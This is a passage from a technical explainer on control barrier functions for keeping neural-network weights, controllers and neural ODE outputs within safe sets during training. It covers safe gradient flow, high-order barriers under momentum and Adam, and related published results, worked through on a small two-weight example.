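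Allibhoy and Cortés also derive the flow in a second way, in which the λᵢ themselves are the control inputs and each pushes the weights along the gradient of its constraint. Under the conditions below, the two derivations lead to the same velocity. One can therefore search for m multipliers instead of a velocity with as many components as there are weights. Let M be the m × m matrix with entries ∇hᵢ·∇hⱼ, and let qᵢ = ∇hᵢ·∇L − αhᵢ. The multipliers then minimize

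½λᵀMλ − qᵀλ over all λ ≥ 0

The number of weights matters only for computing the inner products.

### What the theorems guarantee

A safe velocity exists because the weights can be frozen, but the safe velocity closest to the uncorrected one may not vary smoothly. For example, take the flat function h = −x³ from earlier, and suppose x would move at velocity 1 without correction. Just inside the boundary x = 0, the barrier inequality limits the velocity to at most α|x|/3. At the boundary, ∇h = 0, so the inequality allows any velocity and the correction leaves it at 1. The corrected velocity therefore jumps from almost 0 to 1 at the boundary, and a run that starts there leaves the set.

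Constraint qualifications rule this out. The Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition (MFCQ) requires that, at every point of the safe set, some direction increases all the active constraints (those with hᵢ = 0) at once. With one constraint, this means that ∇h is nonzero on the boundary. With several, it can fail even if every gradient is nonzero. For example, only two points satisfy both a² + b² ≤ 3 and ab ≥ 1.5, and at each of them any direction that increases one constraint function decreases the other. The linear independence condition (LICQ) is stronger and requires the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent.

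Assume that MFCQ holds on the whole set, and that the gradients of the loss and the constraints are locally Lipschitz. Allibhoy and Cortés prove four things:

- The safe set is forward invariant.
- It is also asymptotically stable, so runs that start slightly outside approach it.
- The loss never rises while the weights are in the set.
- The flow stands still at exactly those points of the set that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the usual first-order conditions for a constrained minimum.

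MFCQ alone may be too weak to guarantee local Lipschitz continuity. Allibhoy and Cortés derive the continuity from MFCQ, but Gao and Martínez restate the result with an added constant-rank condition, which requires every group of active constraint gradients to keep the same rank near each point. The added condition matters only when there are several constraints, because a single non-zero gradient has rank 1 and still has rank 1 at nearby points. Networks can violate all of these conditions, as later sections explain.

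The result on the loss follows from the form of the velocity. Substituting ∇L = −v + Σλᵢ∇hᵢ into dL/dt = ∇L·v, and using the fact that ∇hᵢ·v = −αhᵢ whenever λᵢ > 0, gives

dL/dt = −‖v‖² − αΣλᵢhᵢ

Neither term can be positive inside the set, but outside it some hᵢ is negative and the loss can rise. For example, the perfect solution a = b = √2 lies outside the disc with R² = 3. If a run starts there, the flow moves it back towards the boundary, and the loss climbs from 0 towards 0.125.

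Not every KKT point is a minimum. The three in the disc are the two best points, ±(√1.5, √1.5), and the origin, where the loss is 2. A run that starts exactly on the line a = −b goes to the origin and stays there. Almost every other start leads to one of the best points, but the invariance theorem does not depend on this and would hold even if training did not reduce the loss.

Allibhoy and Cortés need stronger assumptions to prove that every run converges to a KKT point. The set must be bounded, LICQ must hold throughout it, and the loss and constraints must be real-analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series). They also require α to exceed the largest absolute curvature of L − Σλᵢhᵢ at any KKT point, which is 3 for the two-weight network in the disc. This bound on α is sufficient but not necessary, since the run above converged with α = 1.

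### The role of α, and projected gradients

As before, a smaller α makes the weights slow down earlier. For the run from a = b = 1, the effect is as follows:

| α | ab when the correction starts | Time until ab = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 7.5 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 16.8 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| no limit | 1.5 | 0.27 |

The last row is projected gradient flow, an older method. It follows −∇L in the interior and removes any outward component of the velocity at the boundary. Allibhoy and Cortés prove that, at each point of the safe set, the velocity of safe gradient flow tends to the projected one as α grows. The projected velocity is discontinuous, however, so ordinary existence and uniqueness theorems, including the version of Nagumo's theorem used above, do not apply. In the table, the run reaches the boundary at a speed of 0.87 and stops instantly. Projected gradient flow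 is also undefined outside the safe set, whereas safe gradient flow is well defined in a neighbourhood of the set and returns to it at a rate of α.

Near the best point in the disc, a larger α speeds up convergence only across the boundary, where deviations shrink like e^(−αt). Deviations along the boundary shrink like e^(−t) whatever α is. With finite steps, a large α reduced the range of step sizes that kept the set invariant in Allibhoy and Cortés's preliminary experiments.

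They compared safe gradient flow with other continuous-time methods on a small convex problem with two variables and two constraints:

| Method | Stays in the set | Reaches the constrained minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty for violations | No | Only approximately |
| Logarithmic barrier | Yes | Only approximately |
| Saddle-point dynamics | No | Yes |
| Projected gradient flow | Yes, with sudden changes of velocity | Yes |
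| Safe gradient flow | Yes | Yes |

Saddle-point dynamics, the basis of many methods for constrained machine learning, also adds λ∇h to the gradient step. But it adjusts λ gradually, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it while the constraint holds, though never below zero. If the weights start inside the disc with λ at zero, λ stays at zero until they leave. The run from (1, 1) would cross the boundary exactly as it does without correction.

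### A robust version, and a controller that stays stable while it learns

Safe gradient flow uses up its whole allowance: when the correction is active, h falls as fast as the inequality permits. That leaves nothing to absorb errors. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a stricter condition, whose general form they later named robust safe gradient flow:

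∇h·v ≥ −αh + (β/2)‖v‖²

for some β > 0. The faster the weights move, the more margin they need. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), with α = 4, the original inequality lets both weights move at the full velocity of 1. With β = 1 the robust version slows them to 0.83.

The extra term is there to pay for the curvature of h. If K is a Lipschitz constant for ∇h, a step of size η from θ to θ + ηv gives

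h(new) ≥ (1 − αη)h + (η/2)(β − Kη)‖v‖²

Both terms are non-negative if the weights start in the set and η ≤ min(1/α, β/K). The set is then invariant under the discrete steps as well as the flow. The argument does not use the loss, so the set remains invariant even if a wrong loss gradient harms learning.

These papers apply barrier conditions to training itself. They use reinforcement learning to train policies, which are rules that choose an agent's actions. The loss is minus the expected reward, and the constraint is a limit on an expected cost such as time spent inside obstacles. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), Mestres and colleagues add the constraint ‖θ‖² ≤ C, which keeps the weights in a ball, as in the running example. They can calculate this constraint's value and gradient exactly, so the weights are certain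 to stay in the ball as long as the steps are small enough and the program has a solution. They have to estimate the expected cost from trial runs, and they prove only that it stays within its limit with high probability.

In a simulation of a robot crossing a floor plan with obstacles, the method earned more reward over five random seeds than constrained policy optimization, a well-known earlier method. It also stayed within the safety limit throughout, or returned to it after an unsafe start. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, all the methods stayed within the limit and the new one again earned more reward. The policies were weighted sums of 400 or 1,000 fixed bump-shaped functions, with no hidden layers to train.

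*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) instead uses robust safe gradient flow to keep a controller stabilizing at every step of its training. The robot's position x obeys dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and a nominal controller u = −Kx (where K is now a matrix of gains) should bring it to the origin. A safety filter changes u as little as necessary to avoid obstacles, by solving a CBF program for the robot's position. This filter can create false resting places at the edge of an obstacle, where the controller's push and the filter's correction cancel and the robot stops, much as the two weights stop at the edge of the disc.

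The aim of training is to remove such traps by adjusting K and the filter's own settings. The loss measures how far the robot is from the origin, both during a simulated run and at its end. If K ever stops stabilizing the system, the loss can become enormous, and training may not recover. This is why Chen, Mestres and colleagues want every iterate to satisfy the stability condition. The construction has three parts:

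- K is stabilizing if some positive definite matrix Q makes −AQ − QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ positive definite, where Y = KQ. This condition is linear in Q and Y, so these become the trained parameters.
- A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when the determinants of all its top-left square blocks are positive. Requiring each determinant to exceed a small tolerance turns the matrix conditions into ordinary constraints hᵢ ≥ 0. For a robot in the plane there are seven constraints in all, including those on the filter.
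- Each training step simulates the robot from 512 random starting positions, estimates the gradient of the loss, and solves the robust program for the next parameters.

The proof of invariance is the one given above. Since the determinants do not depend on the simulations, sampling errors cannot make the controller unstable.

The experiments covered three planar environments. In a disc-shaped room, the initial controller had two undesired equilibria on the wall, one of which was stable and attracted nearby trajectories. Training removed both. With one round obstacle, at least one undesired equilibrium is theoretically unavoidable, and training left only an unstable one. In a rectangular room with five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three stable undesired equilibria. After training, every remaining equilibrium except the origin was unstable, and every sampled trajectory reached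 the origin.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues compare each trained controller only with the one they started from, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary gradient descent would have lost stability on the same problems, or how much the constraint slowed learning. The controller is also linear and tiny, with 11 independent numbers in the planar case. The determinant constraints rely on that linearity and have no direct equivalent for a neural network.

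### Weight laws in adaptive control

Engineers have long had another reason to bound a network's weights during learning. In adaptive control, a network inside the controller learns to cancel unknown forces while the machine is running, with no separate training phase. If the weights grow without bound, the controller could lose control of the motors.

The weight laws come from a Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that the designer arranges to fall over time. In the simplest case the unknown force is θ*·φ(x), where φ is a known list of functions and θ* the ideal weights. The controller uses an estimate θ instead. The tracking error e, the difference between the machine's desired and actual state, then obeys

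de/dt = −ke + (θ* − θ)·φ

with k > 0. Take V = ½e² + ‖θ* − θ‖²/(2γ), where γ is a learning rate. Differentiating gives

dV/dt = −ke² + (θ* − θ)·(eφ − (1/γ)dθ/dt)

The weight law dθ/dt = γeφ makes the last bracket zero, so V cannot increase. This bounds both the tracking error and the weights.

In a deep network the output is not linear in the weights, and this cancellation is only approximate. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) replaces φ with the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights, written Φ′, and uses the law

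dθ/dt = proj(γΦ′ᵀe − γσθ)

The term −γσθ is weight decay. The operator proj keeps the weights within a bound that the designer chooses. A standard smooth version does not change the velocity in the interior. In a thin layer near the boundary, it removes a growing share of the velocity's outward component by adding a multiple of ∇h, as safe gradient flow does. The proof requires the bound because the error of the linear approximation grows with the distance from the ideal weights, and only a limit on the weights keeps that error finite.

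Projection does not spoil the Lyapunov argument if the allowed set is convex and contains θ*, because an inward push then has no component away from θ* and can't increase V. To choose such a set, the designer has to know in advance how large the ideal weights are. The disc with R² = 3 can't contain θ*, because it contains no weights with ab = 2.

Recent papers extend these laws. *Lyapunov-Based Graph Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies projected updates to networks that pass messages between agents, and notes that the law works for any architecture whose derivative with respect to the weights can be written down. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) sums the update over stored data points, which makes it more like ordinary training on a data set. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds noise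 to the weight law so that the network explores, and as a result proves only probabilistic bounds on the tracking and weight errors.

A Lyapunov-based law comes with a proof about the machine's behaviour as well as its weights, but the proof applies only to one control task and one error signal. Safe gradient flow works with any smooth loss and any safe set that meets the constraint qualifications, but it guarantees only membership of that set, not performance.

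### The cost with many weights and constraints

For a single constraint, the closed form requires one extra gradient, ∇h, and two inner products. If the safe set is a ball, ∇h is −2θ, and the extra computation is negligible compared with computing ∇L. If h depends on the network's outputs, for example by limiting its loss on a set of safety tests, computing ∇h requires another backward pass through the network.

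Enforcing many constraints on a large network takes a lot of memory and computation. A hundred gradients for a network with a billion weights take up 400 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Once the inner products are available, the remaining program has only a hundred variables, but Parimi, Ramteke and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal-Manifold Annealed KKT Flows for Constrained Optimization*, write that the computation per solver iteration grows with the cube of the number of constraints. They also object that the number of iterations has no fixed upper limit. At that rate, going from 100 constraints to 10,000 multiplies the computation per iteration by a million.

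Some large sets of constraints still take little compute to enforce because the constraints don't interact. Suppose every weight must satisfy |θᵢ| ≤ c. A billion weights have two billion constraints, but each constraint involves only one weight, so the quadratic program splits into a separate problem for each weight. The solution clips the velocity of each weight to the range from −α(c + θᵢ) to α(c − θᵢ). Likewise, separate norm limits for each layer require applying the closed form only once per layer.

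When the constraints do interact, an approximation can replace the quadratic program. Parimi and colleagues use a flow equivalent to the logarithmic barrier, which sets λᵢ = μ/hᵢ for a small μ > 0. Each multiplier then depends only on its own constraint, so the computation grows linearly with the number of constraints. The corrected velocity is also the negative gradient of a single function, L − μΣlog hᵢ, and for a network one backward pass through that function would compute it without storing the separate gradients. However, the weights stop short of the optimum. In the disc with μ = 0.01, the run from (1, 1) ends at ab ≈ 1.48 with a loss of 0.135 instead of 0.125. Parimi and colleagues shrink μ gradually to close this gap. On models of power grids with 9 and 57 nodes, their method came within 0.4 per cent of the benchmark optimum.

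Alternatively, one can merge the constraints into one. Chen, Mestres and colleagues do this for the obstacles in their safety filter, with the function

h̃ = −(1/β) log(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βhₘ))

where β is now a smoothing parameter. This value is never greater than the smallest hᵢ, so h̃ ≥ 0 implies that every constraint holds, and it is smaller by at most (log m)/β. Applied to weights, it would bring back the closed form for a single constraint. With a million constraints and β = 100, the merged set gives up a margin of at most 0.14 in the value of h. Raising β reduces that loss, but it also makes h̃ curve more sharply where several constraints meet, and the robust flow then needs smaller steps.

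## High-order barrier functions and training with momentum

Safe gradient flow chooses the velocity of the weights afresh at every moment. Most training runs for large networks use momentum instead, which carries part of the velocity v over from one step to the next:

v(new) = βv − η∇L(θ)
θ(new) = θ + v(new)

The constant β, often 0.9, sets how much of the old velocity survives. For small steps, the weights move like a ball rolling over the loss surface with friction:

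dθ/dt = v
dv/dt = −γv − ∇L(θ)

Each step now covers √η units of time, instead of η as in gradient flow. The velocity v is measured on this time scale, and the friction is γ = (1 − β)/√η. For example, γ = 1 when β = 0.9 and η = 0.01.

Some sets that are invariant under gradient flow are not invariant under training with momentum. Gradient flow never carries the two-weight network from ab < 2 past the target ab = 2. With momentum and γ = 1, a network that starts at weights (1, 1) with velocity (1, 1) reaches ab ≈ 2.87 before turning back. The loss can also rise, but the energy L + ½‖v‖² decreases at the rate γ‖v‖². The energy starts at 1.5 in this example, so the loss can never exceed 1.5 and ab can never exceed 2 + √3 ≈ 3.73.

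### Relative degree

Now add a correction u to the gradient step, so that dv/dt = −γv − ∇L + u, and differentiate a constraint h(θ) ≥ 0 along the motion:

dh/dt = ∇h·v
d²h/dt² = v·(∇²h)v + ∇h·(−γv − ∇L + u)

Here ∇²h is the matrix of second derivatives of h. The correction u appears only in the second line, so no choice of u can make the barrier inequality dh/dt ≥ −αh hold at a given instant. The relative degree of the constraint is the number of times h must be differentiated before u appears, which is 1 for gradient flow and 2 for momentum.

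*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) introduces the problem with a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. The distance changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two speeds. The driver controls the acceleration and cannot change that difference instantly, so the car has to start braking while the gap is still wide.

### A chain of barrier functions

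The remedy is to restrict the velocity as well as the position. Define a chain of functions, starting from the constraint:

ψ₀ = h
ψᵢ = dψᵢ₋₁/dt + αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

where r is the relative degree and each αᵢ is an increasing function with αᵢ(0) = 0, usually multiplication by a positive constant. Only the last function, ψᵣ, contains the input. If every state with ψ₀, …, ψᵣ₋₁ all non-negative has some permitted input that makes ψᵣ ≥ 0, then h is a high-order control barrier function (HOCBF).

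Suppose that a run starts with ψ₀, …, ψᵣ₋₁ all non-negative, and that the controller keeps ψᵣ ≥ 0. Xiao and Belta's proof works backwards along the chain:

1. By definition, ψᵣ ≥ 0 means dψᵣ₋₁/dt ≥ −αᵣ(ψᵣ₋₁). This is the ordinary barrier inequality for ψᵣ₋₁, which starts non-negative and therefore stays non-negative.
2. But ψᵣ₋₁ ≥ 0 means dψᵣ₋₂/dt ≥ −αᵣ₋₁(ψᵣ₋₂), so ψᵣ₋₂ stays non-negative for the same reason.
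3. Repeating the argument leads down to ψ₀ = h, so the constraint holds at all times.

(The comparison lemma in their paper is missing a minus sign that the proof needs.) The argument assumes that solutions exist for all time. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) drops this assumption by requiring the condition to hold on an open region around the certified set and using a theorem of Brezis instead of Nagumo's.

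*High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the proof guarantees invariance only for the intersection of the sets ψᵢ₋₁ ≥ 0, not for the original safe set h ≥ 0. With momentum, a run can be inside the safe set but already moving too fast to stop before leaving it.

An earlier version of the idea is the exponential CBF, which Nguyen and Sreenath introduced in 2016. For relative degree 2 and constant α₁ and α₂, the final condition is

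d²h/dt² + (α₁ + α₂) dh/dt + α₁α₂h ≥ 0

If this holds with equality, h is a combination of e^(−α₁t) and e^(−α₂t). Nguyen and Sreenath start from the linear equation and choose its decay rates, a standard technique called pole placement. The rates have to be real, because complex ones would make h oscillate through zero. Xiao and Belta show that linear αᵢ give exactly this construction, and extend it to other increasing functions. In their cruise control simulations, the results depended heavily on whether the functions were square-root, linear or quadratic.

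### The two-weight network with momentum

In an illustrative calculation, the safe set is the disc a² + b² ≤ 3, the weights start at (1, 1) with velocity (1, 1), and γ = 1. At the start, h = 1 and dh/dt = −4, and friction exactly cancels the pull of the gradient, so the uncorrected acceleration is zero. Without correction, the run leaves the disc after about 0.23 time units.

With α₁ = α₂ = 4, the first link of the chain is

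ψ₁ = dh/dt + 4h = −4 + 4 = 0

so the start is on the edge of the certified set. The second link is

ψ₂ = d²h/dt² + 4 dh/dt + 4ψ₁ = (−4 − 2(u₁ + u₂)) − 16 + 0

For ψ₂ to be non-negative, u₁ + u₂ must be at most −10, and the smallest correction that achieves this is (−5, −5). The closed form from safe gradient flow also gives this correction as λ∇h, where λ is the shortfall in ψ₂ without correction (20) divided by ‖∇h‖² (8).

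From then on, ψ₁ stays at zero and h = e^(−4t). The weights approach the best point in the disc, where the correction balances the gradient as it did without momentum.

With α₁ = 3, ψ₁ would be −1. The weights would be just as safe, but the start would lie outside the certified set, so the theorem would not apply. The same holds for any α₁ below 4. Xiao and Belta note that a larger α₁ generally fixes this, unless h is already zero and falling.

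Larger values of α₁ and α₂ postpone the braking. The table gives the size of the correction to each weight:

| α₁ = α₂ | Correction at the start | Largest correction | Time until ab = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0 | 6.1 | 0.39 |

No setting can bring the largest correction below about 2.4, the constant force needed to stop each weight in the remaining distance of 0.22. If the correction can't exceed that force, training from this start will leave the safe set, even though h = 1 initially.

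### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem depends on five conditions, and training meets some of them more easily than a robot does.

- The dynamics are known. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, stress that errors in the model can void the guarantee. To protect a 38-gram quadrotor from wind, they learn the unknown force in flight and add a margin for the remaining error, so their guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. In training, the program computes the gradient before it applies the step. Even an inaccurate gradient is therefore a known number when the program calculates the correction. Uncertainty enters if h itself has to be estimated from data.
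- Enough derivatives exist. With momentum, h must be twice differentiable and the condition contains ∇²h multiplied by v. For a ball this product is just −2v. For a constraint on the network's outputs it takes extra passes through the network, and with ReLU activations the second derivatives do not exist everywhere. A relative degree of 3 would also bring in second derivatives of the loss.
- The relative degree is the same everywhere, or at least a valid correction exists wherever it changes.
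- The run starts inside every set in the chain. Training usually starts with zero velocity, and then ψ₁ = α₁h, which is non-negative whenever the weights are safe. The condition matters when someone imposes a constraint halfway through a run, and resetting the velocity to zero restores it.
- The required correction is available. If its size is limited, the program that computes it may have no solution. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, report that this often happens when the limits are tight or the αᵢ are fixed by hand. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) adds a further constraint that keeps the program solvable, but a suitable one is not guaranteed to exist.

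No physical actuator limits u in software, but a very large correction requires very small steps for the discrete run to follow the continuous one.

### Where the correction has no effect

In the second derivative of h, ∇h multiplies the correction. For the disc, ∇h = −2θ, which is zero at the origin. Under gradient flow this was harmless, because the barrier inequality there reads 0 ≥ −αh. With momentum, the curvature of h leaves a negative term behind. At the origin, with α₁ = α₂ = 4,

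ψ₂ = −2‖v‖² + 48

whatever u is. A run that crosses the centre of the disc at a speed above √24 ≈ 4.9 therefore has no valid correction, although it is as far from the edge as it can be and ψ₁ = 12. Nearby, a valid correction exists but is enormous. At a speed of 6 and a distance of 0.01 from the origin, its size is about 1,200.

*Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same flaw for a point on a line with the constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0. The controller's output tends to infinity as a fast-moving point approaches x = 0, and the solution breaks down in finite time.

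Lanza, Köhler and colleagues (2026) prove in *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* that no barrier function h for a bounded interval has relative degree 2 everywhere. To have relative degree 2, h must depend only on the position, since otherwise the input would appear after one differentiation. But a smooth function that is positive inside the interval and not outside it must have a maximum inside the interval, where its derivative is zero. The same reasoning applies to every bounded safe set of weights with a non-empty interior. An HOCBF may still exist, but it has to handle the points where ∇h is zero.

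If the speed is bounded, a larger α₂ is enough. At the origin with α₁ = 4, a speed of 6 requires α₂ ≥ 6. When the speed has no known bound, several other constructions are available.

The rectified barrier of Ong and colleagues uses the velocity only when it is dangerous. One version is

H = h when ψ₁ ≥ 0
H = h − ψ₁² when ψ₁ < 0

This is an ordinary CBF for the momentum flow, provided that ψ₁ ≥ 0 wherever the input has no effect. The disc meets this condition because ψ₁ = 3α₁ at the origin. H also certifies some starting points that the chain excludes. For the starting point above, α₁ = 3.5 gives ψ₁ = −0.5 but H = 0.75. With α₁ = 3, H = 0, so the point is on the boundary.

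In a simulation of an aircraft with a limit on its pitch angle, the HOCBF controller had no solution after about 10.9 seconds, as the pitch passed through zero. The rectified controller kept working as the pitch passed through zero and held it within the limit. Its correction can jump where the extra term switches on, so Ong and colleagues switch it on slightly early. They also warn that badly chosen settings can still produce large inputs.

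Backstepping begins with a simpler problem. If we could set the velocity directly, which velocity k(θ) would be safe? Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions*, then subtract a penalty for deviating from it:

H(θ, v) = h(θ) − ‖v − k(θ)‖²/(2μ)

with μ > 0. The input now loses its effect only when v = k(θ), and there the velocity is safe by design. For the disc one can take k = hθ, which points outward but shrinks to zero at the edge. It satisfies the barrier inequality with α = 6. At (1, 1) it equals (1, 1), so the running start has H = 1 and is well inside the certified set.

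The target k must be twice continuously differentiable. Safe gradient flow, otherwise the natural choice, does not meet this requirement because it has a kink where its correction switches on. In the example on a line, Ong and colleagues found that the standard backstepping barrier certified a smaller set than the rectified one.

Lanza and colleagues also steer towards a target velocity, but their controller needs no model of the forces. For −1 < x < 1, one version keeps the velocity within 1 of −x/(1 − x²). This guarantee is strict, since at x = 0.5 the point can move outward at a speed of no more than 0.33.

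Adaptive barriers change the αᵢ during the run. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) multiplies each αᵢ by a penalty function pᵢ(t), and further barrier conditions keep the penalties non-negative. Since the controller can also choose how p₁ changes, it has a second way to satisfy the condition when u has no effect. At the origin of the disc, with both penalties equal to 1, the condition becomes

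−2‖v‖² + 12 dp₁/dt + 48 ≥ 0

A speed of √30 ≈ 5.5 is too fast for the fixed chain but is acceptable if p₁ rises at a rate of at least 1.

Designing the equations that govern the penalties remains a challenge, however, according to *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021). *BarrierNet* uses a neural network to supply the penalties and trains it together with the controller. The barrier confines the state of the vehicle or robot being controlled, not the network's weights.

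### Published safe flows with momentum

Very few papers apply these ideas to an optimizer's own momentum. *Safe Feedback Optimization through Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines safe gradient flow with HOCBFs, but the higher relative degree comes from a physical system the optimizer steers. Gao and Martínez's accelerated safe gradient flow (October 2026) is the closest match to the construction above. It starts from a standard momentum flow and replaces its acceleration with the closest one that satisfies the second-order barrier condition for every constraint.

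Gao and Martínez prove that the set of safe weights with safe velocities is invariant, and that the flow's only resting point in it is the constrained minimum. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss. Plain gradient flow converges at a rate proportional to 1/κ and the momentum flow at a rate proportional to 1/√κ, so for κ = 10,000 the difference is a factor of 100. Gao and Martínez also show that the safe version of the momentum flow keeps the faster rate if α₁ = 1/√κ and α₂ is large enough. The proof treats the correction as a constraint force in mechanics and bounds the work it does.

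These results assume a strongly convex loss (one that curves upward in every direction by at least a fixed amount) and concave constraint functions. The two-weight loss violates the first assumption because it curves downward at the origin along the line a = b. The convergence rate and the unique resting point depend on convexity, but the invariance argument doesn't. The only experiment used a two-variable problem with κ = 100. The accelerated flow stayed in the safe set and reached the minimum sooner than safe gradient flow.

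To ensure that a correction exists for any positive α₁ and α₂, Gao and Martínez require that at every safe point some direction increases all the constraint functions at once. Concave constraints with a strictly safe point do not guarantee this, although the paper states that they do. The disc has both properties, but at the origin no direction increases h to first order. Their more general condition, which lets α₂ depend on the speed, does cover the disc when speeds are bounded.

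*Accelerated First-Order Optimization under Nonlinear Constraints* (Muehlebach and Jordan, 2023) lets the velocity jump instead. The method follows ordinary momentum until the weights hit the boundary, then treats the impact as a collision. Depending on a coefficient of restitution, the new velocity is either the closest one to the old velocity that doesn't point outward, or one that points back inward. In the two-weight example without bounce, the run hits the edge at time 0.23 with a speed of about 0.96 per weight and stops immediately at the best point.

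The method uses only active or violated constraints, so it suits problems with around a million variables and constraints. Muehlebach and Jordan prove convergence to stationary points for non-convex problems as well, under the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition and some further assumptions. But with finite steps, the weights are only guaranteed to stay near the safe set, and the step size controls how near. They tested the method on sparse regression and signal recovery, not on neural networks.

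### Adam, and correcting the weights directly

Adam's two running averages, m of the gradient and q of its square, belong to the state along with the weights, so the full state has three numbers per weight. A model with a billion weights becomes a dynamical system with three billion dimensions. Leaving out Adam's start-up adjustments, its continuous-time version is

dθ/dt = −m/(√q + ε)
dm/dt = c₁(∇L − m)
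dq/dt = c₂((∇L)² − q)

where all operations apply to each weight separately, ε is a tiny constant, c₁ = (1 − β₁)/η and c₂ = (1 − β₂)/η. With η = 0.001 and the default settings, c₁ is 100 and c₂ is 1. The analysis that follows is an illustration, not a published theorem.

If the correction u is added to the gradient, for example through a penalty in the loss, dh/dt again does not contain u and the relative degree is 2. But u now enters both averages, the second as (∇L + u)². The barrier condition is then quadratic in u, so a quadratic program can no longer find the smallest correction. Adding u only to the first average makes the condition linear again.

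Adam also has a regularity problem because it normally starts with q = 0, where the square root is not Lipschitz. Replacing √q + ε with √(q + ε²) removes this problem.

A program can avoid the higher relative degree altogether by changing the weights as well as the gradient:

dθ/dt = −m/(√q + ε) + u

Now u appears in dh/dt and can cancel the whole update. Every differentiable h is a CBF again, and the closed form from safe gradient flow applies with Adam's update in place of −∇L. AdamW, Lion and Muon apply weight decay in this direct way. Lion and Muon also average past gradients, but their bounds on the weights need no chain of conditions.

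The same method works for ordinary momentum. From weights (1, 1) and velocity (1, 1), with α = 2, a direct correction of (−0.5, −0.5) to dθ/dt satisfies the barrier inequality immediately, whereas the chain with α₁ = 2 excludes this start. Direct correction is usually the simpler choice for training in software, but it does not change the stored averages, which can keep pushing the weights towards the boundary for some time after the gradient has changed direction. The theorem that the loss never rises inside the safe set also no longer applies, because the uncorrected update is no longer minus the gradient.

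## Barrier conditions inside a neural ODE, and why a feedforward network lacks them

In the constructions so far, the state is the list of weights, which changes over training time. *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead applies barrier conditions to a network's output while the network is computing it. The method changes weights to control that output, but its guarantee covers only outputs and relies on the output changing continuously throughout the computation.

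### Neural ODEs

A neural ODE computes its answer by solving a differential equation:

dx/dt = f(x; θ)

The function f is a neural network that outputs a velocity, and t is the time in this equation, not training time. The input sets the starting state x(0), a numerical solver integrates the velocity up to some time T, and x(T) is the answer. When the task is to predict a motion, the whole trajectory is the answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that the solver can adjust its step sizes, so the network has no fixed number of layers. Training is slow because the solver must evaluate f many times.

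The two-weight network can serve as f. Then dx/dt = abx, and the output after time 1 is e^(ab) times the input, so the neural ODE doubles its input when ab = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

### A condition on the last layer

Let h(x) ≥ 0 be a specification for the output, such as "stay out of this region". The barrier inequality for it is

ψ₁ = ∇h(x)·f(x; θ) + α₁h(x) ≥ 0

The last layer of f usually has no activation function. In that case f = Wz, where z holds the activations of the last hidden layer and W holds the last layer's weights, so ψ₁ is linear in W. At each solver step, a quadratic program can therefore find the weights closest to the trained ones that satisfy the inequality. The solver uses these weights for one step and solves the program again at the new state. Xiao and colleagues call this invariance propagation, because a condition on the output becomes a condition on the weights.

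Suppose the output of the two-weight example must never exceed 3, so that h = 3 − x. Let b = 1 and a = 0.69. An input of 2 would normally end at 4. With α₁ = 1, the inequality requires a ≤ (3 − x)/x, which is 0.5 at x = 2, so the program lowers a from 0.69 to 0.5 at once. The output then follows

x = 3 − e^(−t)

and reaches 2.63 at time 1, by which point a has fallen to 0.14. For the next input, a starts again at 0.69. The correction also affects some inputs that were never in danger: an input of 1 ends at 1.97 instead of 2, because the inequality slows the output as it approaches the limit.

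Another illustrative calculation shows that changing the last layer amounts to correcting the velocity. The smallest change to W that alters the velocity by a vector d is dzᵀ/‖z‖², with size ‖d‖/‖z‖. The closest safe weights therefore produce the closest safe velocity, as in safe gradient flow. This holds however many of the layer's weights the program may change, provided they include all the weights leaving at least one hidden neuron with a non-zero activation. If every hidden activation is zero, changing the weights does not affect the velocity, and the program may have no solution. Xiao and colleagues therefore advise choosing weights that can influence every component of the output.

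### Inner layers

A weight in an inner layer acts through an activation function, so ψ₁ is not linear in it and finding the closest safe value is no longer a quadratic program. Xiao and colleagues get around this by giving the chosen weights, written θ below, dynamics of their own:

dθ/dt = Aθ + Bu

The matrices A and B are fixed, and u is a new input. The simplest choice, which they use in their spiral experiment, is A = 0 and B = the identity, so that u is just the rate at which the weights change. Differentiating ψ₁ along the motion of both the output and the weights gives

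ψ₂ = (∂ψ₁/∂x)·f + (∂ψ₁/∂θ)·(Aθ + Bu) + α₂ψ₁

This expression is linear in u, and requiring ψ₂ ≥ 0 is a second-order barrier condition like the one needed for momentum. As with momentum, the guarantee holds for runs that start with h ≥ 0 and ψ₁ ≥ 0.

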